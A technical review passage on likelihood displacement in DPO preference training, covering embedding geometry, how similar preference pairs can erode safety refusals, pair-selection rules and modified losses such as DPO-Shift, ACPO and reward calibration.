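The theory of displacement by Razin and colleagues is linked to neural collapse only through its method, which uses the unconstrained features model. Mixon and colleagues introduced this model, which replaces the network with a separate list of numbers, or embedding, for each training example that training can move anywhere. In a test with three classes of three examples each, gradient descent starting near zero came close to neural collapse. The model doesn't cover new examples, since it has embeddings only for the training set, but it is simple enough to analyse.

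Razin and colleagues use the same simplification, in which every possible text has its own hidden embedding and all texts share the unembeddings. They analyze how probabilities change at a given moment, not where the embeddings end up after long training. Their theorems don't assume that any embeddings have collapsed or will collapse.

The simplification also explains why inner products of hidden embeddings matter in the theory. Once two responses differ, an update at a position in one response can affect a position in the other only through the unembeddings. The update adds a multiple of the first position's hidden embedding to some tokens' unembeddings. At the second position, those tokens' logits then change by that multiple times the inner product of the two hidden embeddings. If the embeddings were at right angles, these logits would not change.

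### Crowding before training

Hidden embeddings are rarely at right angles, and nearly all the inner products that Razin and colleagues measured in Llama-3-8B were positive. Updates to one response will therefore normally affect the other, which makes these measurements the best evidence that crowding contributes to displacement.

But nearly all pairs are crowded in this sense, so crowding can't explain why only some cause displacement. In the percentile experiment, the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings did not predict displacement.

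Crowding strengthens both the upward push on the preferred response and the downward side effect. Suppose every hidden embedding is the sum of a common vector and a part at right angles to it. The common vector affects the CHES score only when the two responses differ in token count, because at equal lengths it adds the same amount to both terms of the score and cancels. Among pairs of equal length, the part of the embeddings that the responses do not share with all other text therefore separates harmful pairs from harmless ones.

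The positive inner products are also not evidence of dimensional collapse. They could come from a large average embedding, as they do in the four-point example, where the embeddings have full effective rank.

The Persona experiment is the strongest evidence that collapse is not a necessary cause. Probability shifted within five steps of training on two one-token answers. These answers share a hidden embedding, so there was no set of response embeddings that could collapse. The geometry of the unembeddings can still matter, but that explanation is separate from collapse. In the refusal experiment, about twelve updates were enough to cause harm, whereas neural collapse appears late in long training.

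### Effective rank during preference training

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that effective rank rose during DPO, whereas it should fall if preference training caused dimensional collapse. They followed Tülu 3.1, a model built on Llama-3.1-8B, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as whether a maths answer is right. At each checkpoint, they ran the model on 15,000 passages of web text and computed the effective rank of the hidden embeddings at the last token.

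Effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then fell steadily during reinforcement learning. The paper plots these changes but doesn't state the values in its text. It attributes the rise during DPO to the loss's similarity to a contrastive loss with one negative, since contrastive training of image networks also tends to raise effective rank. This explanation is only an analogy, because the paper doesn't test whether the contrastive form of the loss causes the rise.

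The study also covered pretraining, in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. Effective rank first dropped sharply, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again while performance on several tasks improved. So a fall in effective rank doesn't necessarily mean that a model is getting worse. But models do need many directions. Keeping only the ten strongest reduced OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on a set of science questions from 97.0% to 15.5%.

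The study is useful but indirect evidence about displacement. It covers one model's preference training and doesn't report whether preferred responses lost probability. Web text may also show expansion while the embeddings of two refusals to the same request move closer together. By the study's own account, its findings are mainly correlational. *GRRR* (2026) shows no sign of collapse either, as the effective rank of the weight matrices in Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Mistral-7B hardly changed between supervised fine-tuning and DPO. However, a small change in weights can still change the embeddings a good deal.

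### A shift shared by both responses

The closest measurements of hidden embeddings during displacement come from Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*. They compared each model's hidden embeddings before and after preference training and found that nearly all had moved by roughly the same vector. The average shifts for preferred and rejected responses had cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.996.

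A shift like this doesn't change the effective rank, which is computed after subtracting the average embedding. Adding (0, 3) to all four embeddings in the earlier example leaves the effective rank at 2. But it raises the logit of a token with unembedding (0, 2) by 6 in all four cases, which multiplies that token's probability relative to a token with unembedding (1, 0) by about 400. Outputs can therefore become extremely concentrated without any dimensional collapse.

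Researchers trained Llama-2-7B on lists of driving decisions, using a loss that ranks responses by their average log-probability per token. The model ranked the best response first in 99.5% of new lists, but almost all the answers it generated repeated the meaningless token "textt". The same method produced highly concentrated or repetitive outputs in 14 of 17 base models.

In four of these runs, adding the shift to the original model's hidden embeddings also lowered the log-probabilities of both responses by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the margin between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. A loss that depends only on the margin does little to stop such a shift.

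The evidence that the shift caused the repetition is strong. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model made the repeated token dominate on every test prompt, while adding random vectors of the same length did not. In the damaged Llama-2-7B model, subtracting half of the shift's effect on the logits cut the share of repetitive or otherwise degenerate answers from 100% to 0%.

Ordinary DPO is much less prone to this failure. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback pairs. SimPO is a loss that averages over tokens and uses no reference model. The third column shows the margin per token at which the loss's gradient is almost zero. The fifth column divides the shift's boost to one token by the original model's preference for its top token, so a value above 1 means the boosted token typically outranks the original top token.

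| Loss | Training length | Margin per token | Length of shift | Boost relative to preference | Repetitive or nearly empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1 times | 42 | 84 | 1.92 | 99% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 3 times | 2.4 | 85 | 1.29 | 80% |
| DPO | 1 times | 0.3 | 14 | 0.08 | 3% |
| DPO | 3 times | 0.3 | 44 | 0.12 | 1% |

The shift still grew under DPO, so it could account for part of the fall in both probabilities. But the shift doesn't seem to depend on similar pairs, because supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses alone also produced one. That shift had a length of 56 and was nearly the same for preferred and rejected text, though no token came to dominate. The experiments don't compare near-duplicate pairs with distinct ones. A more direct test would train on each kind separately and measure the shared shift, the effective rank and the preferred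 responses' probability in each run.

The squeezing effect wouldn't predict the repeated tokens either. It favours the token that is already most likely, but the original models typically placed these tokens 17 to 39 log units below the most likely one.

### Narrower outputs

Less extreme concentration is common after fine-tuning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 15 tasks. They measured diversity as the distance between the answers' embeddings, which came from a separate model. The table shows each stage's change as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

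| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 |
| Think, which reasons first | −62 | −4 | +4 |

They also applied the effective-rank formula to the similarities among the 16 answers. The base model gave the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct answers per prompt, and the final models about 1.8. Outputs therefore became less varied during DPO in OLMo 3, while hidden embeddings spread out during DPO in Tülu 3.1. This is not a direct comparison because the models differ, but it fits the point that output diversity and embedding spread can move in opposite directions.

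A model also becomes less diverse when it puts more probability on the preferred response, so narrower outputs don't imply displacement. Some of the lost diversity is the loss of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, just 38% of the drop in diversity remained on MBPP, a set of programming problems, but 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

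## Choosing and building better pairs

If similar pairs cause harmful displacement, developers can leave them out or build better ones. But published advice conflicts on whether the two responses in a pair should be far apart or close together. Much of the conflict comes from the word "close", which usually refers to quality and only occasionally to the text or the model's embeddings.

### Filtering the refusal data

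Razin and colleagues tried three remedies for the fall in refusals. The first was to train on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, which compare the two responses' average hidden embeddings. The second was to train on all the pairs with an added supervised term. The third was to replace the models' own responses with "gold" pairs from the benchmark, in which a refusal is always preferred to a compliant answer. The table shows how the preferred responses' average log-probability changed during training.

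| Training data | Gemma, DPO | Llama, DPO | Gemma, IPO | Llama, IPO | Refusal rate with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | −73.4 | −65.9 | Fell sharply |
| All pairs, with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | +10.1 | +20.3 | Did not fall |
| Lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | −45.9 | −29.2 | Rose more than with the supervised term |
| Gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | +27.4 | +26.2 | Did not fall |

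The paper shows the refusal rates after each remedy only in a bar chart. Filtering did best on refusals even though the preferred responses still lost probability. This fits the view in *ECHO* that such losses are routine and not harmful in themselves.

The researchers tried weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for the supervised term. The largest worked best for Gemma, so a still larger one might have raised refusals further. However, when both responses in these data comply with an unsafe request, the term rewards the compliant answer that ranked higher.

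With about 18 pairs, the filtered run probably had one update instead of about twelve. No run in the comparison used 18 randomly chosen pairs, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from training less. Less training could explain why refusals didn't fall, but it doesn't easily explain why they rose.

Keeping up to 15% of the pairs, or about 55, worked similarly well, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept. Either the extra similar pairs or the extra updates could have caused the drop. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025), a study of maths training, uses a design that would help separate these two explanations. It compares selected pairs with random ones from the same pool, using the same number of steps, batch size and learning rate.

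The gold run had about as many updates as the run on all pairs, so a lack of training can't explain its result. But its learning rate was lower, and its responses came from other models. The filtered and gold runs have different weaknesses, but both suggest that training is safer when one response refuses and the other complies.

Developers may not need CHES to find such pairs. Llama refused 74.4% of the training prompts, and more than 70% of its pairs had two refusals. If Llama refused at the same rate when it generated the pairs, at most about 9% of them (33 pairs) had one refusal and one compliant answer. The judge had already labelled every response, so a program could have selected those pairs directly, but the comparison doesn't include this filter.

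### Mining rules from contrastive learning

In contrastive learning, choosing informative negatives is called mining. Some mining rules use the positive to avoid negatives that are too hard. Xu and colleagues describe semi-hard mining as taking the nearest negative that is still farther from the anchor than the positive is. Some text retrieval systems use a stricter positive-aware threshold, which keeps a negative only if its score is clearly below the positive's.

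Suppose a search query has a similarity of 0.80 to the passage labelled as relevant, and four other passages score 0.84, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.10. Taking the hardest negative would select the passage at 0.84. Semi-hard mining would select the one at 0.78. If negatives may score at most 95% as high as the positive, the ceiling is 0.76, and this rule would select the passage at 0.70. The ceiling is there because people have usually labelled only a few passages per query, so an unlabelled passage that scores close to the positive may well be relevant too.

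Applying these rules to preference pairs requires a substitute for similarity to the anchor. If the substitute is a quality score, semi-hard mining selects the highest-scoring response that still scores below the preferred one, and the two scores are often nearly tied. A positive-aware threshold becomes a minimum gap in quality, which many projects already use. *DharmaOCR*, for example, requires a gap of at least 200 points when either response scores 900 or more, and sets no maximum gap.

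The closer equivalent is the model's own probability for each response, since the prompt is the anchor. Semi-hard mining would then select the most likely response that is still less likely than the preferred one. This avoids very unlikely rejected responses, which do the most damage according to the squeezing account. But it also excludes every pair in which the model favours the rejected response, and *ξ-DPO* (2026) points out that training still has to correct the order of those pairs.

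Neither version limits how similar the two responses are. Xu and colleagues also describe methods that choose rejected responses for their closeness to the preferred one, and these would select near-duplicates. A developer worried about both similarity and squeezing would need to set both a maximum similarity between the responses and a minimum likelihood for the rejected one.

### Tests of a middle band

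The most direct test of a middle band uses reward rather than similarity or likelihood. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses per UltraFeedback prompt from each of four Llama and Mistral models and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt they kept seven responses: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean reward and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained each of the four models with DPO on each of the 21 possible pairings, which produced 84 trained models.

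The best results usually came from pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way had a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points higher than with the usual pairing of the best and worst samples. When the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was 34.6%.

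Training loss was lowest for pairs of the best and worst samples, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. For pairs of the two highest-scoring positions, the loss hardly fell, presumably because the model could hardly distinguish the responses. No pairing made a model worse than it was before DPO, so pairs with nearly equal rewards wasted training in this experiment but did not cause the overall damage that the pairs of refusals did.

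For everyday use, Xiao and colleagues suggest taking the worst of five random samples as the rejected response, which they describe as an effective stand-in for the position two standard deviations below the mean reward. If rewards follow a normal distribution, however, the worst of five averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 200 about 2.7. The best range for the rejected response may therefore be fairly broad, and the main lesson may be to avoid the extreme low end.

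*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly argues that DPO lacks a learning signal when the preferred and rejected responses are nearly the same. It also argues that the quality of the preferred response matters more than making the rejected response even worse, which adds little once the two differ enough.

The best cut-off probably varies by dataset. *ξ-DPO* reduces the weight of pairs that the model already separates by more than a cut-off. Raising the cut-off to the 99.9th percentile sharply degraded a Llama model on data with small gaps and made it produce repetitive text. Lowering it to the 95th percentile weakened a Mistral model on data with large gaps.

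Experiments that vary a cut-off also tend to vary the amount of data. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum rating gap from one point to five reduced the data from 148,764 pairs to 1,815. A model trained on the smaller set could do worse simply because the set is smaller.

No study seems to have tested a band defined by both text similarity and likelihood. *P²-DPO* comes closest in practice. It removes pairs with incoherent text and pairs whose difference in log-probability falls outside the range −0.174 to 0.208. However, these limits come from percentiles of the data rather than a comparison of different bands.

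Some current projects may avoid risky pairs by accident. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) sampled four responses per prompt, paired the highest and lowest scorers, and dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This cutoff was meant to reduce length bias, but it would also drop the birdhouse and fishtail-braid pairs, whose rejected responses were about twice as long as the preferred ones and whose raw CHES scores were among the highest in UltraFeedback.

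### Theoretical arguments for small and large gaps

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends pairs with a small implicit reward gap, which is β times the margin relative to the reference model. It argues that these pairs produce larger gradients, so the model learns more from them.

This argument considers only DPO's weight on the pair. The size of an update also depends on the length of the difference between the two responses' gradients, g⁺ − g⁻. In the earlier two-parameter example, that length is 0.14 for the near-duplicate pair and 3.6 for the distinct one. Even if the distinct pair's weight had shrunk from 0.5 to 0.1, it would still move the parameters about five times as far as the near-duplicate pair would at a weight of 0.5. A small gap can mean that a pair is difficult for a good reason, but it can also mean that the model would learn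 almost nothing from it.

*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) recommends the opposite kind of pair, in which the preferred response has both a much higher reward and a much higher probability than the rejected one. Its theorem shows that such pairs can make DPO converge faster, but faster convergence isn't necessarily safer, because a rejected response that the model would hardly ever write should also cause the most squeezing.

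*Less is More* (2025) found many preference pairs with margins near zero, by both reward score and implicit reward, in TL;DR, UltraFeedback and the Anthropic dialogues. The training loss fell much more slowly on these pairs. The paper attributes this to ambiguous labels, though near-duplicate text would also slow training.

### Keeping close pairs but changing how to train on them

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers shouldn't discard pairs whose two responses have similar ratings. In UltraFeedback, about half the pairs have ratings less than one point apart. However, when the researchers trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three groups, the group with the largest rating gaps gave the best results and the group with the smallest gave the worst.

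Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, from largest gap to smallest, then runs supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs. MixDPO beat DPO on three benchmarks that use AI judges, with the clearest gains in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

The supervised stage ignores the rejected response, so this is not evidence for using near-duplicates in DPO. A chosen response can be worth imitating even when comparing it with the rejected one is useless. MixDPO is therefore consistent with Razin and colleagues' view that some pairs are bad for preference training, but it still gets some value from those pairs through supervised training.

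For safety data, the rule would also need a check on whether the preferred response is acceptable. Fine-tuning on that response teaches the model to refuse an unsafe request if both responses refuse, but to comply if both comply, and the gap between their ratings can't distinguish these cases.

### Minimal revisions

Some developers make the two responses similar on purpose. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) took answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had GPT-4 Turbo improve them while changing as little as possible. The original became the rejected response and the revision the preferred one. The small edits are meant to avoid the many irrelevant differences between independently written answers, which a model may learn along with the relevant ones.

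They compared these pairs with three other datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. The table shows how similar the pairs were and how DPO changed Llama's score on two 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Shared tokens are the tokens that appear in both responses, as a percentage of those that appear in either. Each score is the best of 18 checkpoints, which inflates every run's score.

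| Preferred and rejected responses | Shared tokens | Edit distance in characters | Change in score, June | Change in score, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answer over Llama's original | 43% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +5.05 |
| Two Llama answers, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo | 39% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +5.20 |
| Two answers from other models, ranked by a judge | 18% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +4.30 |
| New GPT-4 Turbo answer over Llama's original | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 | −3.10 |

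The revisions were not strictly near-duplicates. Their average edit distance was 1,108 characters, whereas the pairs in the sentiment test differed by a single word, and two ordinary samples from Llama were almost as similar as the revision pairs. We can therefore conclude little from these results about pairs that differ in one label or number.

With DPO, the revised pairs did no better than ordinary ranked samples. The large gain came with APO-zero, a loss that separately raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, instead of using only the margin between them. The best checkpoint trained with it improved by 7.65 points on the June questions and 5.95 on the August ones. The revisions seem to help most when the loss controls whether each response's probability rises or falls, which fits the theory of gradient entanglement.

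The table's last row is a reason not to make responses as different as possible. There too, the stronger model wrote the preferred response and Llama the rejected one, but DPO made Llama worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant differences between the answers. In both datasets, the rejected responses were likely and the preferred ones unlikely, to similar degrees, so the squeezing effect doesn't readily explain why the results differed.

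### Hard preference sampling

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, recommend rejected responses that are close to the preferred one in reward. Their method, Hard Preference Sampling, adapts the sampler of Robinson and colleagues, with a response's reward in place of its similarity to the anchor. It draws a rejected response y with probability proportional to

exp( γ · reward(y) )

where γ sets the hardness. With γ at 5, a response with a reward of 0.8 is about 20 times as likely to be drawn as one with a reward of 0.2. With γ at −5, the odds are reversed. Zou and colleagues raised γ from −5 to 5 during training, so the model started with easy comparisons and met the hard ones only later.

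They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the Anthropic dialogues and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, after adding 100 generated responses per prompt. On the Anthropic dialogues, an AI judge preferred the new model in 58.7% of comparisons and a model trained with ordinary DPO in 13.6%. On the safety data, it preferred the new model in 56.1% and the DPO model in 11.2%. The rest were ties. In a small study with 30 prompts, people rated the new model's answers 3.93 out of 5 on average and the DPO model's 3.82.

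Zou and colleagues rely most on the margin between preferred and rejected responses, which rose from 0.35 to 2.72 on the Anthropic dialogues. They interpret a larger margin as fewer harmful outputs, but the refusal experiment shows that the margin can grow while probability moves to harmful responses outside the pair. On the safety data, the margin hardly improved, from −5.44 to −5.36, and the average reward of the answers fell slightly, from 0.417 to 0.407.

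### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What makes a pair close | Who wrote the responses | Result for close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues | Hidden embeddings | The model in training | Refusals fell with DPO |
| Xiao and colleagues | Reward | The model in training | DPO helped least |
| Pang and colleagues | AI ratings | Various models | DPO did worst, but supervised training helped |
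| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | Wording | The model in training, with revisions by GPT-4 Turbo | Small or moderate gains with DPO, larger ones with APO-zero |
| Zou and colleagues | Reward | People's chosen datasets and a related Llama model | Better answers by an AI judge, little gain in margin on safety data |

Similar wording tends to be less of a problem when the two responses differ clearly in quality. A stronger model's revision usually fixes something, while two refusals with similar rewards may differ only by accident. Pairs that are close in both text and quality seem to be the worst choice for DPO, because the two responses' gradients interfere and the label provides little useful training signal.

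The source of the responses can't explain the whole disagreement. *DCRM* (2025) groups preference datasets by whether both responses come from the same source. Pairs with small quality gaps did poorly both in Xiao and colleagues' data, where both responses were sampled from one model, and in UltraFeedback, which usually pairs responses from different models.

The results of Zou and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile with the other findings. This may be because their schedule is gradual, so the model has already learned the easy distinctions when it reaches the hard ones. Their 100 extra responses per prompt also give the sampler more choice than an ordinary pair does. Nobody seems to have separated these effects or checked whether the sampled responses had similar text.

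The tasks also differ. Only Razin and colleagues measured how often models refused unsafe requests, and they used small datasets. A method that improves chat answers could still weaken refusals, so its average benchmark score is poor evidence that it is safe for refusal training.

### Choosing among four responses to an unsafe request

Suppose a developer has four 50-token responses to one unsafe prompt. The numbers below are invented. The CHES scores are length-normalized and calculated with response A as the preferred response.

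| Response | Type | Source | Reward | Log-probability per token | CHES with A preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refusal | Model in training | 0.90 | −0.4 | |
| B | Refusal | Model in training | 0.88 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| C | Compliance | Model in training | 0.30 | −0.9 | −1.5 |
| D | Compliance | Another model | 0.10 | −3.0 | −3.5 |

A is the natural preferred response, but the rules disagree about which one to reject:

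| Rule | Rejected response |
|---|---|
| Lowest reward | D |
| Lowest CHES score | D |
| Likeliest response that is less likely than A | B |
| Hard preference sampling with γ at 5 | B in 93% of draws |
| Likeliest response with at most 95% of A's reward | C |
| Likeliest response with CHES below 0 and log-probability per token above −2 | C |

Preferring A to B would repeat the mistake of the refusal experiment, because nothing in the pair makes compliance less likely. Preferring A to D gives the right contrast, and the gold pairs suggest this can work. But D's total log-probability is −150, so the model would almost never write it. Lowering its probability further would have little direct benefit and could cause squeezing.

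C is the best choice here because it is a compliant answer that the model itself produced, and it differs from A in the way that matters. The cut-offs of 0 and −2 are illustrative, as no study has established values for either.

Without C and D, the developer would have only two refusals. Skipping the prompt or fine-tuning on A alone would be safer than running DPO on A and B. If all the model's samples complied instead, the developer would first need to obtain a refusal, for example by giving the model a special instruction to refuse, as in *Index SLM Technical Report*.

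## Changing the loss or the update

A developer who has to keep similar pairs can change how training uses them. Most published remedies give the preferred response a larger share of each update. This usually stops that response's probability from falling, but it weakens the push against the rejected response and, when the two are near-duplicates, can raise both probabilities. An added supervised term appears to be the only remedy with a reported test on refusals of unsafe requests.

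### Two directions and two weights

Chen and colleagues, who derived the safe range for gradient lengths, show that many preference losses differ less than their formulas suggest. If a loss depends on the model only through the log-probabilities of the two responses, each update has the form

w⁺ · g⁺ − w⁻ · g⁻

where g⁺ and g⁻ are again the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and the loss determines only the weights w⁺ and w⁻. These are always equal in DPO and IPO. With unequal weights, the preferred response gains probability and the rejected one loses it if w⁺/w⁻ lies between

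ρ · ‖g⁻‖ / ‖g⁺‖  and  (1/ρ) · ‖g⁻‖ / ‖g⁺‖

where ρ is the cosine similarity of the gradients, assumed positive. Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Below it both probabilities fall, and above it both rise.

The next table shows how the weights affect two invented pairs. Both have a preferred gradient of (2, 0). The rejected gradient is (2.5, 2) in the moderately similar pair and (2.1, 0.1) in the near-duplicate pair used earlier. The rejected weight is 1 throughout.

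| Preferred weight | Moderate pair: preferred | Moderate pair: rejected | Moderate pair: margin | Near-duplicate: preferred | Near-duplicate: rejected | Near-duplicate: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −5.25 | +4.25 | −0.2 | −0.22 | +0.02 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −2.75 | +3.75 | +1.8 | +1.88 | −0.08 |
| 2.5 | +5 | +2.25 | +2.75 | +5.8 | +6.08 | −0.28 |

For the moderate pair, any preferred weight from 1.25 to 2.05 works. At 1.5, the preferred response gains probability, but the rejected one falls only about half as far as under DPO. For the near-duplicate, only weights from 1.050 to 1.052 work. A weight of 1.5 is so far above that range that the margin shrinks, which can't happen with equal weights. A larger preferred weight therefore works well for moderately similar pairs, but for near-duplicates it mostly makes both responses gain probability instead of losing it.

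Extra weight on the preferred response also affects responses outside the pair. The update equals w⁻ · (g⁺ − g⁻) plus (w⁺ − w⁻) · g⁺, which is a DPO step plus a supervised fine-tuning step on the preferred response. The fine-tuning step tends to raise the probability of responses whose gradients resemble the preferred one's. If the preferred response is a refusal, these probably include other refusals. But no choice of the two weights can keep down the probability of a particular third response, because its gradient is not in the update.

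Chen and colleagues base a method called reward calibration on this band. It rescales the two gradients to the same length, which sets the weight ratio to ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖, the middle of the band on a log scale. The method estimates the gradient lengths from the output layer only and smooths the ratios over recent steps, since estimates from single pairs are noisy. This smoothing makes it a poor fit for near-duplicates, because an average over many pairs will rarely fall within a band as narrow as 1.050 to 1.052.

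The models were Pythia, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, each trained for one pass, mainly on UltraFeedback. With calibration, the probability of preferred responses fell in fewer runs, and training took only slightly longer (11.4 hours instead of 11 for Mistral). The benchmark gains are harder to interpret. Calibration raised the Mistral DPO model's average from 24.26 to 36.44, but several other losses reached about 36 without it. The uncalibrated DPO model scored 22.7% on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, which is about what guessing would give. Its training therefore seems to have failed, and calibration seems to have prevented that failure rather than improved an already good model. However, the uncalibrated model did as well as the others on grade-school maths. For Qwen, calibration raised the DPO average by only 0.48 points. None of the benchmarks tested refusals.

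The form of a loss doesn't by itself determine how it behaves. DDRO, which weights the two responses separately, still left the band on Pythia-2.8B. *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?* (2025) similarly argues that one objective can act like supervised learning or reinforcement learning, depending on the data and base model.

### Adding a supervised term

A supervised term adds −λ ln p(y⁺) to the loss, which increases the preferred weight by λ and leaves the rejected weight unchanged. Under DPO with β = 0.1, both weights start at 0.05. If the term covers the log-probability of the whole response, the three values of λ that Razin and colleagues tried in the refusal experiment give starting ratios of preferred to rejected weight of 1.2, 3 and 21.

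The ratio then grows during training, because DPO's weight shrinks as the margin widens. With λ at 0.1, the ratio rises from 3 to about 9 by the time β times the margin reaches 2. Chen and colleagues observed something like this with CPO, which combines a supervised term with a DPO-style loss that has no reference model. CPO's gradients were not very similar, so its band was wide, but the weight ratio often reached or passed the upper edge, and both probabilities rose.

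A joint rise in probability is close to ideal when both responses are sound refusals, since neither should become less likely. This may be why the supervised term kept Gemma and Llama from losing refusals even though most of their pairs were similar. But when both responses comply with an unsafe request, the developer doesn't want either to become more likely.

Preventing displacement may also make models worse at some ordinary tasks. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) cites earlier work in which it improved factual accuracy but hurt performance on open-ended tasks. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that the best probability for preferred responses depends on the task.

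### Weakening the penalty on the rejected response

DPO-Shift (Yang et al.) multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor f between 0 and 1. This keeps the weight ratio at 1/f throughout training, so f = 0.95 gives a ratio of 1.05 and f = 0.5 gives 2.

The factor also makes the loss depend on more than the margin. In the first section's example, training moved the preferred and rejected probabilities either to 0.30 and 0.05 or to half those values, and the DPO loss was 0.640 in both cases. With f at 0.5, the loss is 0.656 for the first outcome and 0.673 for the second. The loss can still fall when both probabilities fall, but only if the rejected response's log-probability drops more than twice as far as the preferred one's.

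Yang and colleagues compare one DPO-Shift step with one DPO step. They prove that the DPO-Shift step changes the preferred log-probability by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f) · ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩. It also changes a smoothed measure of how often the model ranks pairs correctly by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f) · (⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖²), which is usually negative. The table above shows the same trade-off.

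Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B were each trained for one pass over UltraFeedback. With f at 0.95, Llama's perplexity on preferred test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO. (Perplexity is e to the power of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means the responses are more likely.) With f at 1.05, Llama soon produced unreadable text.

The effect on answer quality is much less clear. This table gives scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions whose answers an AI model grades.

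| Factor f | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

Halving the penalty clearly hurt both models. With f closer to 1, the scores rose and fell with no pattern, and differences of 0.2 could be noise. Raising f gradually from 0.95 to 1 gave Qwen its best score, 7.04, but the same schedule gave Llama 6.52, about the same as DPO. DPO-Shift did better in direct comparisons with DPO, but the judge in those comparisons also saw the dataset's preferred response and rewarded answers close to it, which favors any method that makes preferred responses more likely. The tests covered general quality, not safety.

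*ACPO* sets the factor from the progress of training instead of fixing it. With r⁺ and r⁻ for β times each response's log-ratio, and n⁺ and n⁻ for the token counts, the factor is

α = ( r⁺ − δ · (n⁺ + n⁻) ) / r⁻

The experiments set δ to 0.1 and kept α between 0.3 and 0.95. For two 100-token responses, the target margin is 20. If r⁺ is 10 and r⁻ is −5, the formula gives 2, so α stays at its upper limit of 0.95 and the penalty is nearly as strong as in DPO. Once r⁻ reaches −20, α drops to 0.5, and the push on the rejected response weakens. (The paper describes δ as a gain of 0.1 in log-probability per token. Since r includes β, which was 0.1, the gain is really 1 per token.)

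The experiments used 320,000 private preference pairs and InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which take images and text as input. In the run described earlier, DPO left the preferred response's reward near +2, while ACPO kept it near +10 and reached a slightly larger margin. The clearest benchmark comparison is POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in an image.

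| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 88.48 | 86.89 | 89.00 | 89.22 |
| InternVL3-8B | 88.80 | 86.85 | 86.87 | 89.32 |

DPO made both models a little worse at this, and ACPO made them a little better. For the larger model, the fixed factor did almost as well as the adaptive one. *ACPO* attributes the errors under DPO to correct descriptions losing probability. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't compare pairs of similar responses with pairs of distinct ones. They measured hallucination and general ability, and didn't test harmful requests.

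### Changing the divergence

The penalty in DPO's derivation measures distance from the reference model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* replaces this with a more general penalty,

Σ q(y) · f( p(y) / q(y) )

where the sum runs over all responses and f is now a function. KL corresponds to f(t) = t ln t. With t⁺ and t⁻ for the two responses' ratios p/q, and f′ for the derivative of f, the loss becomes

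−ln σ( β · f′(t⁺) − β · f′(t⁻) )

The paper proves that this derivation works for suitably smooth functions f when f′(t) goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero. The function doesn't have to be convex, although earlier work assumed it did.

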